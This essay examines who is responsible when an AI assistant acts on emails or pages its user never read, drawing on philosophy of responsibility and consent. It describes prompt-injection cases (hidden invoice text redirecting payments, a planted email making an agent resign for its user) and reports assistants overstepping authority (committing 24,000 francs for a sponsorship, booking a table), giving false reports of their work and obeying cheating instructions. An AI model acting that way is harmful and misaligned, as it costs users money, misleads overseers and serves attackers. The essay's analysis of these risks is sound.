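# Whose Action Is It When an AI Assistant Acts on Content Its User Never Read?

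## What does it mean for an assistant to act on something its user never read?

An AI assistant carries out tasks for its user, the person who gives it the tasks and in whose name it acts, with tools such as email, a web browser or a payment account. Earlier chatbots returned text and left the user to decide what to do with it. Assistants send the message, book the table or pay the bill themselves, and while doing so they read many things the user doesn't, such as emails, attached invoices and the web pages of shops and airlines. Sometimes one of those documents determines what the assistant does next, so the assistant acts in the user's name and from the user's account because of words the user never saw.

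Whether such an action is the user's own is a question for both ethics and law. There are several kinds of cases, which may not all deserve the same answer, and people who answer quickly tend to have only one kind in mind.

### From a request to a payment

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, divides an assistant's work into stages. After the user gives an instruction, the assistant breaks it into smaller goals, picks tools, runs them, and revises its goals based on the results. This loop can repeat many times before the user hears anything. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email reads the draft and chooses whether to send it, but someone who asks an assistant to book the cheapest flight to next week's conference may get a booking without making any further decision.

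Outside material affects an assistant's actions by changing its plan. For example, an assistant paying bills might plan to pay each open invoice to the account on file. It then opens an email announcing that one supplier has changed banks, and it changes the account number in its plan. The user did not ask for that change, and the supplier could not have caused it without the user's request to pay the bills. Such an email is triggering content, which means that it comes from someone other than the user, the assistant reads it but the user does not, and the action would not have happened without it.

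An assistant that pays the right bill to the right account is working properly, even if it is acting on an email its user never opened. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that people delegate in short, loosely specified requests. They therefore leave the assistant some discretion about how to do the job. To spell everything out, a user would first have to read the inbox, which is the chore they wanted to avoid.

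The assistant uses the user's own access to take the final step. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes assistants as account-level proxies that read, fill in forms and coordinate work inside the user's accounts and within the user's permission. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the agent in the Atlas browser clicks and types just as the user would. A supplier or bank dealing with the account may have no way to tell whether the user or the assistant acted.

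### One inbox, four emails

Suppose a user tells an assistant to "clear my inbox and pay what we owe", then gets on with something else. The only bill to pay is $4,800 to a supplier. The assistant's next steps depend on what is in the inbox.

| Case | What the assistant reads | What it does | What kind of content this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A genuine email from the supplier with new bank details | Pays the supplier at the new account | True information |
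| B | An impostor's email, in the supplier's name, with false bank details | Pays the impostor | A lie that could fool a person |
| C | An invoice with hidden text telling the assistant to send the money elsewhere | Pays whoever planted the text | An instruction aimed at the assistant |
| D | A genuine offer from the supplier of a paid upgrade | Accepts the upgrade | A real offer that nobody authorised it to take |

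In cases A and B the assistant may do the same thing, which is to read that the bank details have changed and then pay. The cases differ in who wrote the email, which the text may not reveal. A user who is content with case A is therefore relying on the same behavior that loses the money in case B.

Reading the email would not necessarily have protected the user either, since criminals wrote this kind of fraud for human readers long before assistants existed. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* summarises the Australian government's description of the fraud, in which criminals take over or imitate an email account, often a supplier's or an executive's, to redirect payments. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, reported a campaign of more than a million such messages, which Microsoft found in August 2026. The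 senders posed as both a company's chief executive and a real software vendor, and asked accounts departments for nearly $50,000.

Case C is an example of prompt injection, which means placing text where an assistant will read it so that the assistant does something its user did not ask for. The term dates from 2022. Security specialists call the attack indirect when the attacker has no access to the AI system and writes something that the system will later process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV ordering the recruiter's software to approve the candidate.

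In a demonstration by OpenAI, an automated attacker that the company had built to probe Atlas planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send the chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the assistant came across the email, treated it as authoritative and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. CyberScoop contrasted this with older fraud, in which the attacker had to persuade a person instead of trying to give orders to an agent that already has the power to act.

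The user in case C could have opened the invoice and noticed nothing, because the decisive words are hidden. The impostor in case B has to give a believable reason for paying a new account, but hidden text may give no reason at all. The cases can overlap, since hidden text can also contain a lie about bank details, and attackers have started to use both methods in one message. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign from October 2026 with fake invoices for about $88,000. The visible text used an expiring discount to pressure a financial controller, while hidden text told any email assistant to forward the invoice to another address. The security firm that spotted the campaign tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified the trick and advised reporting it.

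It is hard to say how often prompt injection succeeds in ordinary use. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Kat He and Zharmagambetov (2026) report a public contest in which some attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts, though newer models have since replaced those. SecurityWeek reported that Google researchers who searched the open web for planted instructions found pranks, search-engine tricks and helpful guidance for AI systems, as well as some malicious attacks. OpenAI advises users to avoid requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden text to influence the assistant. "Clear my inbox and pay what we owe" is that kind of request, but being able to handle such requests is also what makes an assistant worth having.

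In case D, the supplier makes an honest offer, with no deception or attack, and the assistant accepts it. The user had asked the assistant to pay what they owed, and they owed nothing for an upgrade until it accepted. If the request also covered debts the assistant created by accepting offers, it would authorise any purchase. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) describes a small real example. The investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee.

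### The Davos sponsorship

A larger version of case D made the news in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny startup in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, he asked his assistant one January evening to arrange this, then went to bed.

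While Heyneman slept, the assistant searched the internet for people connected with the event, sent them text messages and tried to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least coffee with people he hoped to meet. It succeeded after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, but it had also agreed, against Heyneman's original instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When he told the organisers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend.

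The assistant acted on messages from one side of a negotiation that took place entirely while Heyneman slept. Yao thinks he had authorised it to arrange access to Davos but not to make a major payment. That seems right, but Yao also concedes that such requests can be ambiguous, since a person may authorise broad outreach while intending only meetings. The article does not quote the message Heyneman typed. If he had told the assistant to spend nothing, it broke an explicit limit. If he had never mentioned money, it assumed permission he would have refused, which would be easier to defend.

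### Four questions in one

"Whose action was that?" can be a question about cause. Heyneman's request, the businessman's terms and a product able to agree a price without checking first all helped cause the Davos deal. If any one of them had been missing, the sponsorship probably wouldn't have happened. But identifying causes does little to settle whose action it was. In case A, the supplier's email also helped cause the payment, even though all the supplier did was change banks.

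Someone who asks the same question in anger usually wants to know who is to blame. In cases B and C, the thief is the first to blame, but a user who ignored a warning or a developer who left out an obvious check may also deserve some blame. Case D has no thief, and it is hard to fault a supplier for making an honest offer.

A lawyer may want to know who is legally bound, for example whether the user in case D must pay for the upgrade. Deciding who is to blame doesn't settle this, because a person can be bound by a deal in which nobody did anything wrong, and people can be at fault without a contract being formed. In the published account of the Davos affair, nobody asked a court whether Heyneman owed the 24,000 francs.

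In cases B and C the thief has the $4,800 and may well be out of reach, so the loss falls on someone else, whether that is the user who pays twice, the supplier who goes unpaid or a bank that makes a refund. Heyneman was out nearly €4,000, some of which he might have had to pay anyway, because he wanted to get in and the organisers controlled entry. There was no finding that he was bound or at fault.

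Treating these as one question harms people outside the arrangement most. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that the party who grants permission is often not the one who needs a remedy. Effects on third parties were clear in 30 of the artifacts it examined, yet those people were rarely told of the action or given a way to challenge it. The supplier in case B, still waiting for $4,800, is in that position. Knowing that the impostor caused the loss, or that the user is blameless, does not tell the supplier whether the bill is still due.

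### Owning an action

All four questions look back at something that has already gone wrong. A user deciding whether to rely on an assistant wants to be able to stand behind what it does, which none of the questions quite covers. In this sense, a user owns an action when they have authorised that kind of action, can learn why the assistant took it, can stop or undo it, and can fairly be asked to answer for it. If any of these conditions is not met, the action is not fully the user's own, even if the law binds the user to it.

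A user can authorise a kind of action without approving each instance, or delegation would be pointless, but handing over a password is not enough. *Artificial Id* (2026) argues, in discussing security, that an assistant's possession of the user's credentials is not sufficient evidence that the user authorised a particular act, and that one also has to know what authority the user delegated and whether it covered the attempt. It is hard to settle how the authorised kind of action should be described. Case A fits the description "paying suppliers", but it also fits "paying into an account that first appeared in this morning's email", and many users who would accept the first description would want to be consulted about the second.

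Yao suggests using the log, the time-stamped record of what the assistant read and did, to apply four tests to a harmful step. They are whether a person set an overall objective, whether a chain of steps connects that objective to the act, whether the act was within the permissions granted, and whether the user confirmed the act if it was high-risk, for instance because it was irreversible or legally consequential. On the published facts, the Davos deal passes the first two tests and fails the last.

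Users appear to care particularly about whether an assistant had the authority to act. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose assistant, found that they regretted unauthorised actions rather than incorrect output. They gave the assistant wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work, but wanted confirmation before anything irreversible or visible to others.

To learn why an action happened, a user needs more than a notice that it did. The user might see the same notice, "Paid supplier, $4,800", in cases A, B and C. An attack can be designed to leave no clue in the assistant's final response, which He and Zharmagambetov note is often the only part a user looks at. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate different failures of delegation, and the failures they rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These are perceptions,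 and only 14 to 17 people rated each failure, but Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents involving AI agents that also suggests failures can be hard to notice. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and the true delay could be longer because the record excludes incidents nobody has discovered.

Seventy days is also a long time for a user who might want to stop a payment. Whether users can stop or undo an action depends on what kind of action it is and whether they find out in time. A shop may refund a mistaken purchase, as Vogel says, but nobody can take back an intimate disclosure. The user in case D might cancel the upgrade the next morning, but in case C the money may have left the receiving account by then. Heyneman could in principle have interrupted the negotiation if he had been awake.

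The last condition, that it be fair to ask the user to answer for the action, does not follow from the other three. A product's maker could provide a stop button that nobody could find, or a log that no ordinary person could interpret, and then claim that the user had every means of control. The fairness condition excludes such cases. Fairness also depends on what the user is asked to do. It may be fair to expect an explanation and an apology from someone but unfair to charge them $31,000. Owning an action also differs from being at fault for it. A user who ignored repeated warnings that an assistant sends money unasked may be careless, and so partly to blame for a payment they never authorised and do not own.

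### The secretary who opens the post

Long before computers, employers acted on letters they had never read. When a secretary opens the post, sees that a supplier has changed banks and pays the bill, nobody doubts that the payment is the firm's. The comparison fits most of the example well. Case A is routine office work. Human staff also fall for emails like the one in case B, which is why criminals keep sending them. A secretary who accepted an upgrade without asking would have gone beyond the job, as the assistant does in case D. Kyle Wild, a software engineer who lets an assistant pay his parking tickets and text his friends, told The New York Times that anyone who has had human employees knows they make mistakes too.

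The comparison with a secretary fails in case C. A secretary who found tiny print on an invoice ordering whoever opened it to send the money elsewhere would know that the order did not come from the boss. A language model has no such built-in distinction. David C explains that it receives instructions and data as one stream of text, from which it predicts what comes next. Training it to favour the user's instructions, he says, adds a distinction that the technology does not inherently make. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Defences can make confusion less likely, but he doubts that they will ever eliminate it.

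A secretary is also more likely to stop and ask at the right moment. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues collected, one programmer complained that the assistant went ahead where a human colleague "would pause and ask". Of the 6,623 failures in those posts, 276 involved consequential actions taken without asking, and 81 involved the assistant asking when it should have kept working. These figures do not show how often either happens, because they count complaints, and people may complain more readily about a deleted file than about a needless question.

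A secretary and an assistant also differ in what can happen after a mistake. An employer can ask the secretary what was in the letter and why it seemed genuine, and can give a warning or dismiss them. In a serious enough case, the secretary may also be liable. An assistant can give an explanation, but it isn't always accurate. About a tenth of the failures that Mittal and colleagues counted were false reports of what the assistant had done. An assistant also has no wages or job to lose, so any blame or cost that the secretary would have borne must fall on someone else or go unassigned.

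## Is the user morally responsible for an action whose cause they never saw?

Most philosophers think a person is morally responsible for an action, in the sense that others could fairly praise or blame them for it, only if they had enough control over what they did and knew enough about it. When an assistant acts on an email its user never read, the knowledge condition is at least as hard to settle as the control condition, although philosophers used to assume that knowledge was the easier of the two.

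*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he pressed it freely but didn't know he was starting a treadmill, so he seems blameless unless the mistake was itself his fault. Knowing that he was pressing a button isn't enough, because he has to know what he is doing under an appropriate description. Similarly, a user who types "clear my inbox and pay what we owe" knows that they are paying bills, but may not know that they are paying a thief.

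### Control and knowledge in the four cases

To judge whether the user is responsible, it is more useful to ask whether the assistant is still doing what they asked than whether they had control when it acted. In all four versions of the inbox example, the user is busy with something else when the money moves, so they have no control at that moment. Neither does someone whose standing order pays the rent each month, and nobody doubts that the rent payments are theirs.

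In case A, the user is morally responsible because the supplier gets paid. The user doesn't know about the new account, but they know they are paying the supplier, and that is the description of the action that matters to them. They have done nothing that needs excusing.

In case B, where an impostor sends the new bank details, the knowledge condition fails. The assistant is still trying to pay the supplier, as the user asked, and the user would have stopped the payment if they had known who wrote the email.

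The user also lacks control in case C, where hidden text in an invoice redirects the money. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people have the control responsibility requires when the process that produces their action is their own and responds to reasons. Hypnosis is a standard example of a process that doesn't. They were writing about human psychology, so applying their idea to software is a stretch, but it shows a difference between cases B and C. A supplier's change of bank, if real, would be a good reason to pay a different account. A hidden order to send money elsewhere gives the user no reason to pay anyone, and an assistant that obeys it is carrying out someone else's instructions.

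Case D, the upgrade, is also mainly a failure of control, though no outsider has taken over the assistant. Everything in the supplier's email is true, so better information would not have changed what the assistant did. The assistant had no limit on what it could agree to. The user also didn't know about the upgrade, but the assistant would not have bought it if it had kept to the bills.

### Character and accountability

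According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability. An action is attributable to a person when it comes from their values, and so reveals something of what they care about. Accountability goes further, because it involves making demands of a person and treating them worse if they fall short. That raises questions of fairness, such as whether the person had a reasonable chance to do better. David Shoemaker adds a third kind, answerability, which concerns the person's judgments about what was worth doing.

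The payment in case B reveals nothing about the user's character. A scrupulous user and a selfish one would have lost the same $4,800 to the same email. Asked why they chose that account, the user can only reply that they didn't. But they should be able to say why they let an assistant pay into accounts it had only just read about. They might say that it saved them a morning a week, or that the product's maker had promised it would check. They might also say that they never thought about it, which can be revealing. Angela Smith argues that forgetting a friend's birthday sometimes shows a lack of concern, and never wondering whether one's suppliers get paid could show something similar.

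Some philosophers, including Smith and T. M. Scanlon, think people can be blamed for any action attributable to them, even if they lacked control over it. Their critics think this ignores whether the blame is fair. The disagreement hardly affects the payment to the impostor, which is not attributable to the user and for which it would be unfair to blame them. It matters more for the user's decision to delegate, which was their own act, made with at least some knowledge of the risks.

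### When not knowing is the user's fault

Ignorance doesn't excuse someone who is to blame for being ignorant. Holly Smith calls the earlier act or omission that left the person ignorant a "benighting act". John might have thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread, or ignored a sign above the button. He would then be to blame for Mary's injury because he was to blame for that lapse.

Miller's *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance* gives a medical example. A nurse asks Dr. Adams whether he wants to look at a patient's records before prescribing. He declines, although he knows that records often list allergies, and prescribes a medicine the patient is fatally allergic to. Adams is to blame for the harm even though he didn't know about the allergy.

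Gideon Rosen describes a duty to take steps in advance to learn what one will need to know when the time comes to act. This duty can hardly require an assistant's user to read every email, but it could reasonably require them to find out how much the assistant can spend and whether it will ask before paying a new account. A user who grants unlimited payment powers without checking either is careless in much the same way as Adams was in skipping the records.

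The careless user differs from Adams, who turned down information that would have prevented the harm. The user is more like a drunk driver, who creates a danger and loses the ability to deal with it. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) describes Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too impaired to avoid the accident. He is still responsible, because he had control over whether to get drunk, and everyone knows that alcohol impairs driving. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for the idea that a person can be responsible for something they could not help at the time if it resulted from an earlier choice they could control.

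*In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer, 2016) reports Matt King's view that tracing is unnecessary because recklessness or negligence can fully explain responsibility in such cases. On this view, the user's wrong would be giving the assistant unlimited powers, whatever arrived in the inbox afterwards. If two users choose identical settings, and one gets the genuine email in case A while the other gets the impostor's email in case B, they have been equally careless. Michael Zimmerman makes a similar point about two assassins, one of whom misses because a bird deflects the bullet. In his view, only the successful assassin is responsible for a death, but both are equally blameworthy.

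That seems right for the two users as well. If the user in case B deserves criticism for giving the assistant too much power, so does the user in case A, although people are unlikely to criticize a user when the right supplier got the money.

### How much did the user have to foresee?

Tracing works only if the outcome was, in Manuel Vargas's words, "reasonably foreseeable for that agent at some suitable prior time". In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) says he thinks this requirement causes serious problems for tracing. In the paper's best-known example, Jeff decides at 15 to become a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular with girls. Decades later, as a middle manager, he lays off long-serving employees in a cruel way. Jeff seems responsible for how he treats them, but at 15 he could hardly have foreseen it. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, refine the knowledge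 condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

Fischer and Tognazzini reply that whether the outcome was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. Although the young Jeff could not have foreseen that he would fire those employees on that day, he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. They think that is enough for responsibility.

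The outcome in case C can also be described more narrowly or more broadly. Nobody could have foreseen that this particular invoice would contain hidden instructions to send $4,800 to this particular thief. A specialist could have foreseen that hidden text might redirect a payment, but many ordinary users have never heard of prompt injection. Almost anyone who knows about invoice fraud could have foreseen that a stranger might trick the assistant into paying them. If a broad description is enough, as it was for Jeff, then a user who is to blame for granting unlimited payment powers can also be to blame for the payment, even if they had never heard of the trick that caused it.

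But a description can be too broad. Anyone who uses a tool can foresee that something might go wrong, and that can't make them to blame for everything that does. In an example from Holly Smith, an executive asks a secretary to survey the blood types of the office staff for his daughter's science project, and the secretary reads a spy novel instead. A worker then has an accident and dies because nobody knows his blood type. The secretary should have done the survey, but it would be unfair to blame her for the death, because the survey's purpose had nothing to do with emergencies. Payment limits, by contrast, exist to stop money from going to the wrong people. When a user leaves them off and money goes to the wrong person, the loss is of the kind the limits were meant to prevent.

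Miller thinks foreseeability is still too weak a test. In his example, Jon throws his little brother's chocolate bar into the yard next door, where it kills the neighbour's dog. Jon knows that the dog lives there and that chocolate is bad for dogs, but he doesn't put the two together. The outcome was foreseeable for him. But if he had done everything he could be expected to do and still failed to make the connection, his ignorance was blameless, and most philosophers think blameless ignorance excuses. Miller concludes that people who want to keep both tracing and that excuse should require the person to have actually foreseen this kind of result.

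Many users, like Jon, know that criminals impersonate suppliers and that their assistant acts on emails, but may never have connected the two facts. If they haven't, they are not to blame for the loss under Miller's stricter test. A user who has read OpenAI's advice against broad instructions and gives one anyway has a weaker excuse, because someone has already pointed out the connection.

Rosen and Zimmerman argue for an even stricter condition, that blame for ignorance must trace back to a choice the person made while believing it was wrong. Hardly anyone who switches on automatic payments believes they are doing something wrong, so this condition would excuse nearly every user. It would also excuse most ordinary wrongdoers, which is why most philosophers reject it. William FitzPatrick suggests a more moderate standard, under which ignorance is culpable if the person could reasonably have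 been expected to avoid it, given their abilities and opportunities, and failed to because of a vice such as laziness or overconfidence.

FitzPatrick's standard seems the most useful for assistants because users differ so much. A finance director who has sat through fraud training has little excuse for letting software pay new accounts unchecked. Someone who accepted the default settings of a product advertised as safe has a much better excuse. Some evidence suggests that ordinary people judge similarly. Murray and colleagues found that how responsible people held someone for forgetting depended mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less on how much they seemed to care.

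### Is there a responsibility gap?

If a user took every reasonable precaution and the assistant still did something harmful, there may be nobody to blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that this would happen more and more often with machines that learn. One can set out the argument like this:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and to choose freely among alternatives.
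2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
3. Without being able to predict its actions, neither of them has enough control over some of those actions.
4. So it is unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

Matthias also assumes, without saying so, that the machine cannot be responsible in people's place. He imagines an elevator that has adapted itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and they miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed since it left the factory. Matthias thinks we cannot realistically give up such machines, so moral practice and the law will have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

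An invoice can redirect an assistant even if the assistant learns nothing lasting from it. But Matthias also observes that designers of such machines hand part of their control to the environment in which the machines work, and this describes an assistant reading an inbox very well. The elevator's environment was only office traffic, while an inbox may contain messages from people trying to steal. The gap is therefore smaller in cases B and C, because the thief had both control and knowledge. Case D has no thief, so it is closer to the elevator.

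The argument's weakest point is the idea that control requires predicting particular actions. Matthias says it is no use knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance, because such figures cannot rule out an error. But Dan didn't know which pedestrian he would hit, or whether he would hit anyone. If he can be responsible because of a general risk, so can someone who gives a company card to an assistant they know occasionally buys things unasked.

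Matthias could answer that drunk driving is wrong in itself, while using an elevator isn't, so the elevator case has no earlier wrong to trace the blame to. That is a good defense of a careful user, such as someone who set a sensible spending limit and chose a reputable product but still ended up with an unwanted upgrade. The developer may have been just as careful. Matthias's argument therefore fails as a general excuse for users, but it may be correct about some of them.

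### Three ways to close the gap

One reply is that the people who supervise a machine, or benefit from it, remain responsible for what it does. Matthias partly agrees, granting that operators who run a machine according to its specification normally accept responsibility for the results, and that a manufacturer who hides a product's dangers may be responsible for selling it. Supervision is a good basis for blame when the person is able to supervise. Benefit is a weaker basis, because benefiting from an activity doesn't make a person guilty of its accidents. A user whose assistant saves them several hours a week may still owe something towards the costs when things go wrong.

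Another reply is that several people share the responsibility. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) imagines an assistant that hears its owner complain about a coworker and, without asking, posts damaging lies about the coworker on Twitter. The owner had authorised it to post, the manufacturer had designed it, and years of living with the owner had shaped it. According to the essay, both design and experience would probably have contributed, and nobody could say exactly how much.

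Sharing responsibility between the user and the developer works well when both did something wrong, for example if the user gave the assistant an account it didn't need and the developer let it post without a check. It works less well when neither did. Christopher Kutz's theory of shared responsibility doesn't depend on what each individual caused. In the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, the Allies sent far more planes than they needed to destroy the city, so each pilot could say that their own bombs made no difference. Kutz holds the pilots accountable anyway, because they intended to take part. But a user and a developer have no joint intention to buy an upgrade or defame a coworker, so if neither was careless, they have no blame to share.

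The remaining reply is that someone can take responsibility even if nobody is at fault. Susan Wolf describes a virtue of accepting responsibility for the consequences of one's actions beyond what one's fault strictly requires. David Enoch argues that people sometimes have a duty to take responsibility for things they were not previously responsible for. The user in case B might phone the unpaid supplier, explain what happened and promise to sort it out, without pretending to have done anything wrong. Most people would think less of a user who said only that the software did it.

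This seems to be the best reply for a careful user, because it doesn't require anyone to invent a fault. Its weakness is that someone has to come forward and take responsibility. A developer with lawyers may be slower to do so than an embarrassed user, who would then be left with all of it.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a similar result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

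The user is easy to blame in this way, because their name is on the payment and their request started it. The description fits best when people blame the user for not watching. Matthias points out that people cannot properly supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast for them. An assistant clearing an inbox often has both advantages. Someone who says that the user in case C should have checked every invoice is saying, in effect, that the user should not have used the assistant for that job.

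Elish's description of a crumple zone fits less well when the user made the situation dangerous. Pilots fly the aircraft their airline gives them, but many users choose their own assistant, decide what it may spend, and keep the benefits. Someone who removed a spending limit because the warnings were annoying had real control at that point, and can't claim to be a crumple zone when the money goes missing. The description fits almost exactly when a firm installs the assistant, chooses its settings, and then blames its bookkeeper for a payment that went out under the bookkeeper's login.

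### When not knowing is convenient

The users discussed so far would have preferred to know, but some may be happier not knowing, especially if the assistant gets good results by doing things they would be ashamed to ask for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether vague ways of instructing a machine make people more willing to have it cheat for them.

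In their first study, 597 people took part in a task with ten die rolls. They earned one cent for each reported point, so reporting a six paid six cents whatever the die had shown. One group reported their own rolls, and about 95% were honest. The other groups had a machine report for them and differed in how they instructed it:

| How people instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
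| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train it on | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. The researchers think a dial lets people benefit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat. Even writing explicit rules reduced honesty, which the researchers had not expected.

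The 15% figure does not apply directly to today's assistants, because people instruct them in ordinary language. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in their own words, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own account. That is close to the result for explicit rules and far below that for the dial. People asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents in the die-roll task, and only slightly more in a task about declaring income for tax.

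The larger difference was in how often the agents obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models tested, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. Newer models have since replaced them, so the exact rates may no longer hold. But a person who gives a human employee a dubious instruction can expect some resistance, and these models offered much less.

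The experiments measured what people asked for and what their agents did, not how onlookers would divide the blame among user, assistant and developer. They also involved people who stood to gain from cheating, whereas the user in cases B and C is a victim. The results are therefore more relevant to a user who tells an assistant to get the lowest price by any means and would rather not hear how. That user may know as little about the messages the assistant acted on as the user in case C knew about the hidden text. But they had a reason to avoid knowing, and ignorance is a poor excuse when someone has arranged it for their own benefit.

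## Does handing over a task count as consent to what follows?

Even if a user did nothing wrong, the assistant's developer may argue that they agreed to what happened, because they connected the inbox, linked the bank account and typed "clear my inbox and pay what we owe". If that amounted to consent, the user can't complain that someone moved their money without permission, no matter who received it.

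Consent changes what other people may do. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, calls consent valid when it successfully releases someone from a duty. A surgeon has a duty not to cut people open, and a patient who validly consents to an operation releases the surgeon from that duty. Software has no duties, so the user of an AI assistant releases the company behind it from the company's duty not to touch the user's money.

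### What makes consent valid

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent must be informed and voluntary, and the person giving it must be capable of making the decision. Consent also has a scope, because people agree to an act under a particular description. If a man lets a doctor examine him for testicular cancer, the doctor may not touch him for some other purpose.

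Threats make consent involuntary, so an employee who connects their inbox because a manager threatens to fire them has not freely agreed. It is less clear whether having no good options also makes consent involuntary. Some people think a poor patient who joins a risky drug trial because it is the only way to get the drug does not do so voluntarily. But a rich patient whose only hope is an unpleasant medicine has no decent alternative either, and can plainly consent to taking it. Most users of assistants could pay their bills by hand, so their consent is usually voluntary.

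Lack of information is a more common problem. In one of Dougherty's examples, a patient who is unwilling to become sterile signs a form for prostate surgery because the physician has not told him that it will make him sterile. The physician can't appeal to the signature, because it resulted from the physician's own failure to disclose. How much someone has to disclose depends on what they can be expected to know. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 could not have warned about radioactivity, but one who did the same in 2000 without a warning would not have valid consent. Developers of assistants know about prompt injection, so a developer who hides the risk does not have valid consent either.

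Users don't have to read everything to consent. Dougherty thinks that people who tick a box without reading the terms take responsibility for their ignorance, if the terms are a reasonable length. People who try to understand a risk and fail can also accept it, if they know roughly how likely and how bad the outcome is. A user who can't follow an explanation of hidden text can still understand that a stranger's message might occasionally cost them $5,000.

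But consent is invalid if the person doesn't know the most important facts, even when nobody is at fault. Dougherty imagines a refugee trapped under rubble who gives a thumbs-up when a medic offers, by gestures, to pull them out. The two share no language, so the refugee doesn't know that being moved carries a 50% risk of paralysis, or that they could wait for engineers. The medic has explained as much as possible, but the thumbs-up still isn't valid consent. A user who doesn't know that the assistant can send money is in a similar position.

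### "Paying our supplier" and "paying this account"

O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, argues that someone who consents to something under one description does not automatically consent to it under closely related descriptions, or to its more specific details or consequences. In case A, paying the supplier and paying the new account are the same payment, but the user agreed to it only as a payment to the supplier.

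O'Neill concludes that people consent to rather little. Read strictly, this would mean that the user didn't consent to the payment even in case A, which seems too harsh. A case Dougherty discusses suggests how consent could cover more. Taylor asks for permission to do something to Cameron as a surprise, and Cameron agrees. Cameron doesn't know what Taylor will do, but has plausibly agreed to anything in the broad class of things Cameron would understand by "a surprise". A punch would be surprising, but it is not in that class.

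In the same way, a user who agrees to pay the supplier agrees to payments of that kind, including one into an account they have never heard of. But they have not agreed to every feature such a payment might have. If the supplier's new account was in a country under sanctions, the user could fairly say that this wasn't what they had in mind.

A lot therefore depends on how one describes what the user agreed to:

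| What the user might have agreed to | A: real new account | B: impostor's account | C: hidden text | D: upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying suppliers at the accounts on file | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Paying suppliers what we owe them | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Paying our bills into whatever account the inbox gives | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
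| Doing whatever the inbox seems to call for | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

"Paying suppliers what we owe them" is closest to what the user typed, and it gives the right answer in all four cases. But the assistant may not be able to tell whether a payment fits that description, because a real supplier's email and an impostor's can read the same. The assistant can check whether an account is on file or appears in the inbox. The developer therefore has to build in either a narrower description, which blocks the genuine payment in case A, or a wider one that the user never agreed to.

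A user who keeps using the product without complaint has not necessarily accepted the wider description, though a developer might argue otherwise. O'Neill warns against inferring consent from silence, since people may not object because they haven't noticed or understood what is happening. A user who sees "Paid supplier, $4,800" every month has no apparent reason to object.

### The argument for broad consent in advance

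Delegation would be pointless if users had to approve every payment, so they need to be able to consent to a kind of action in advance. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already do this when they approve rules instead of each action.

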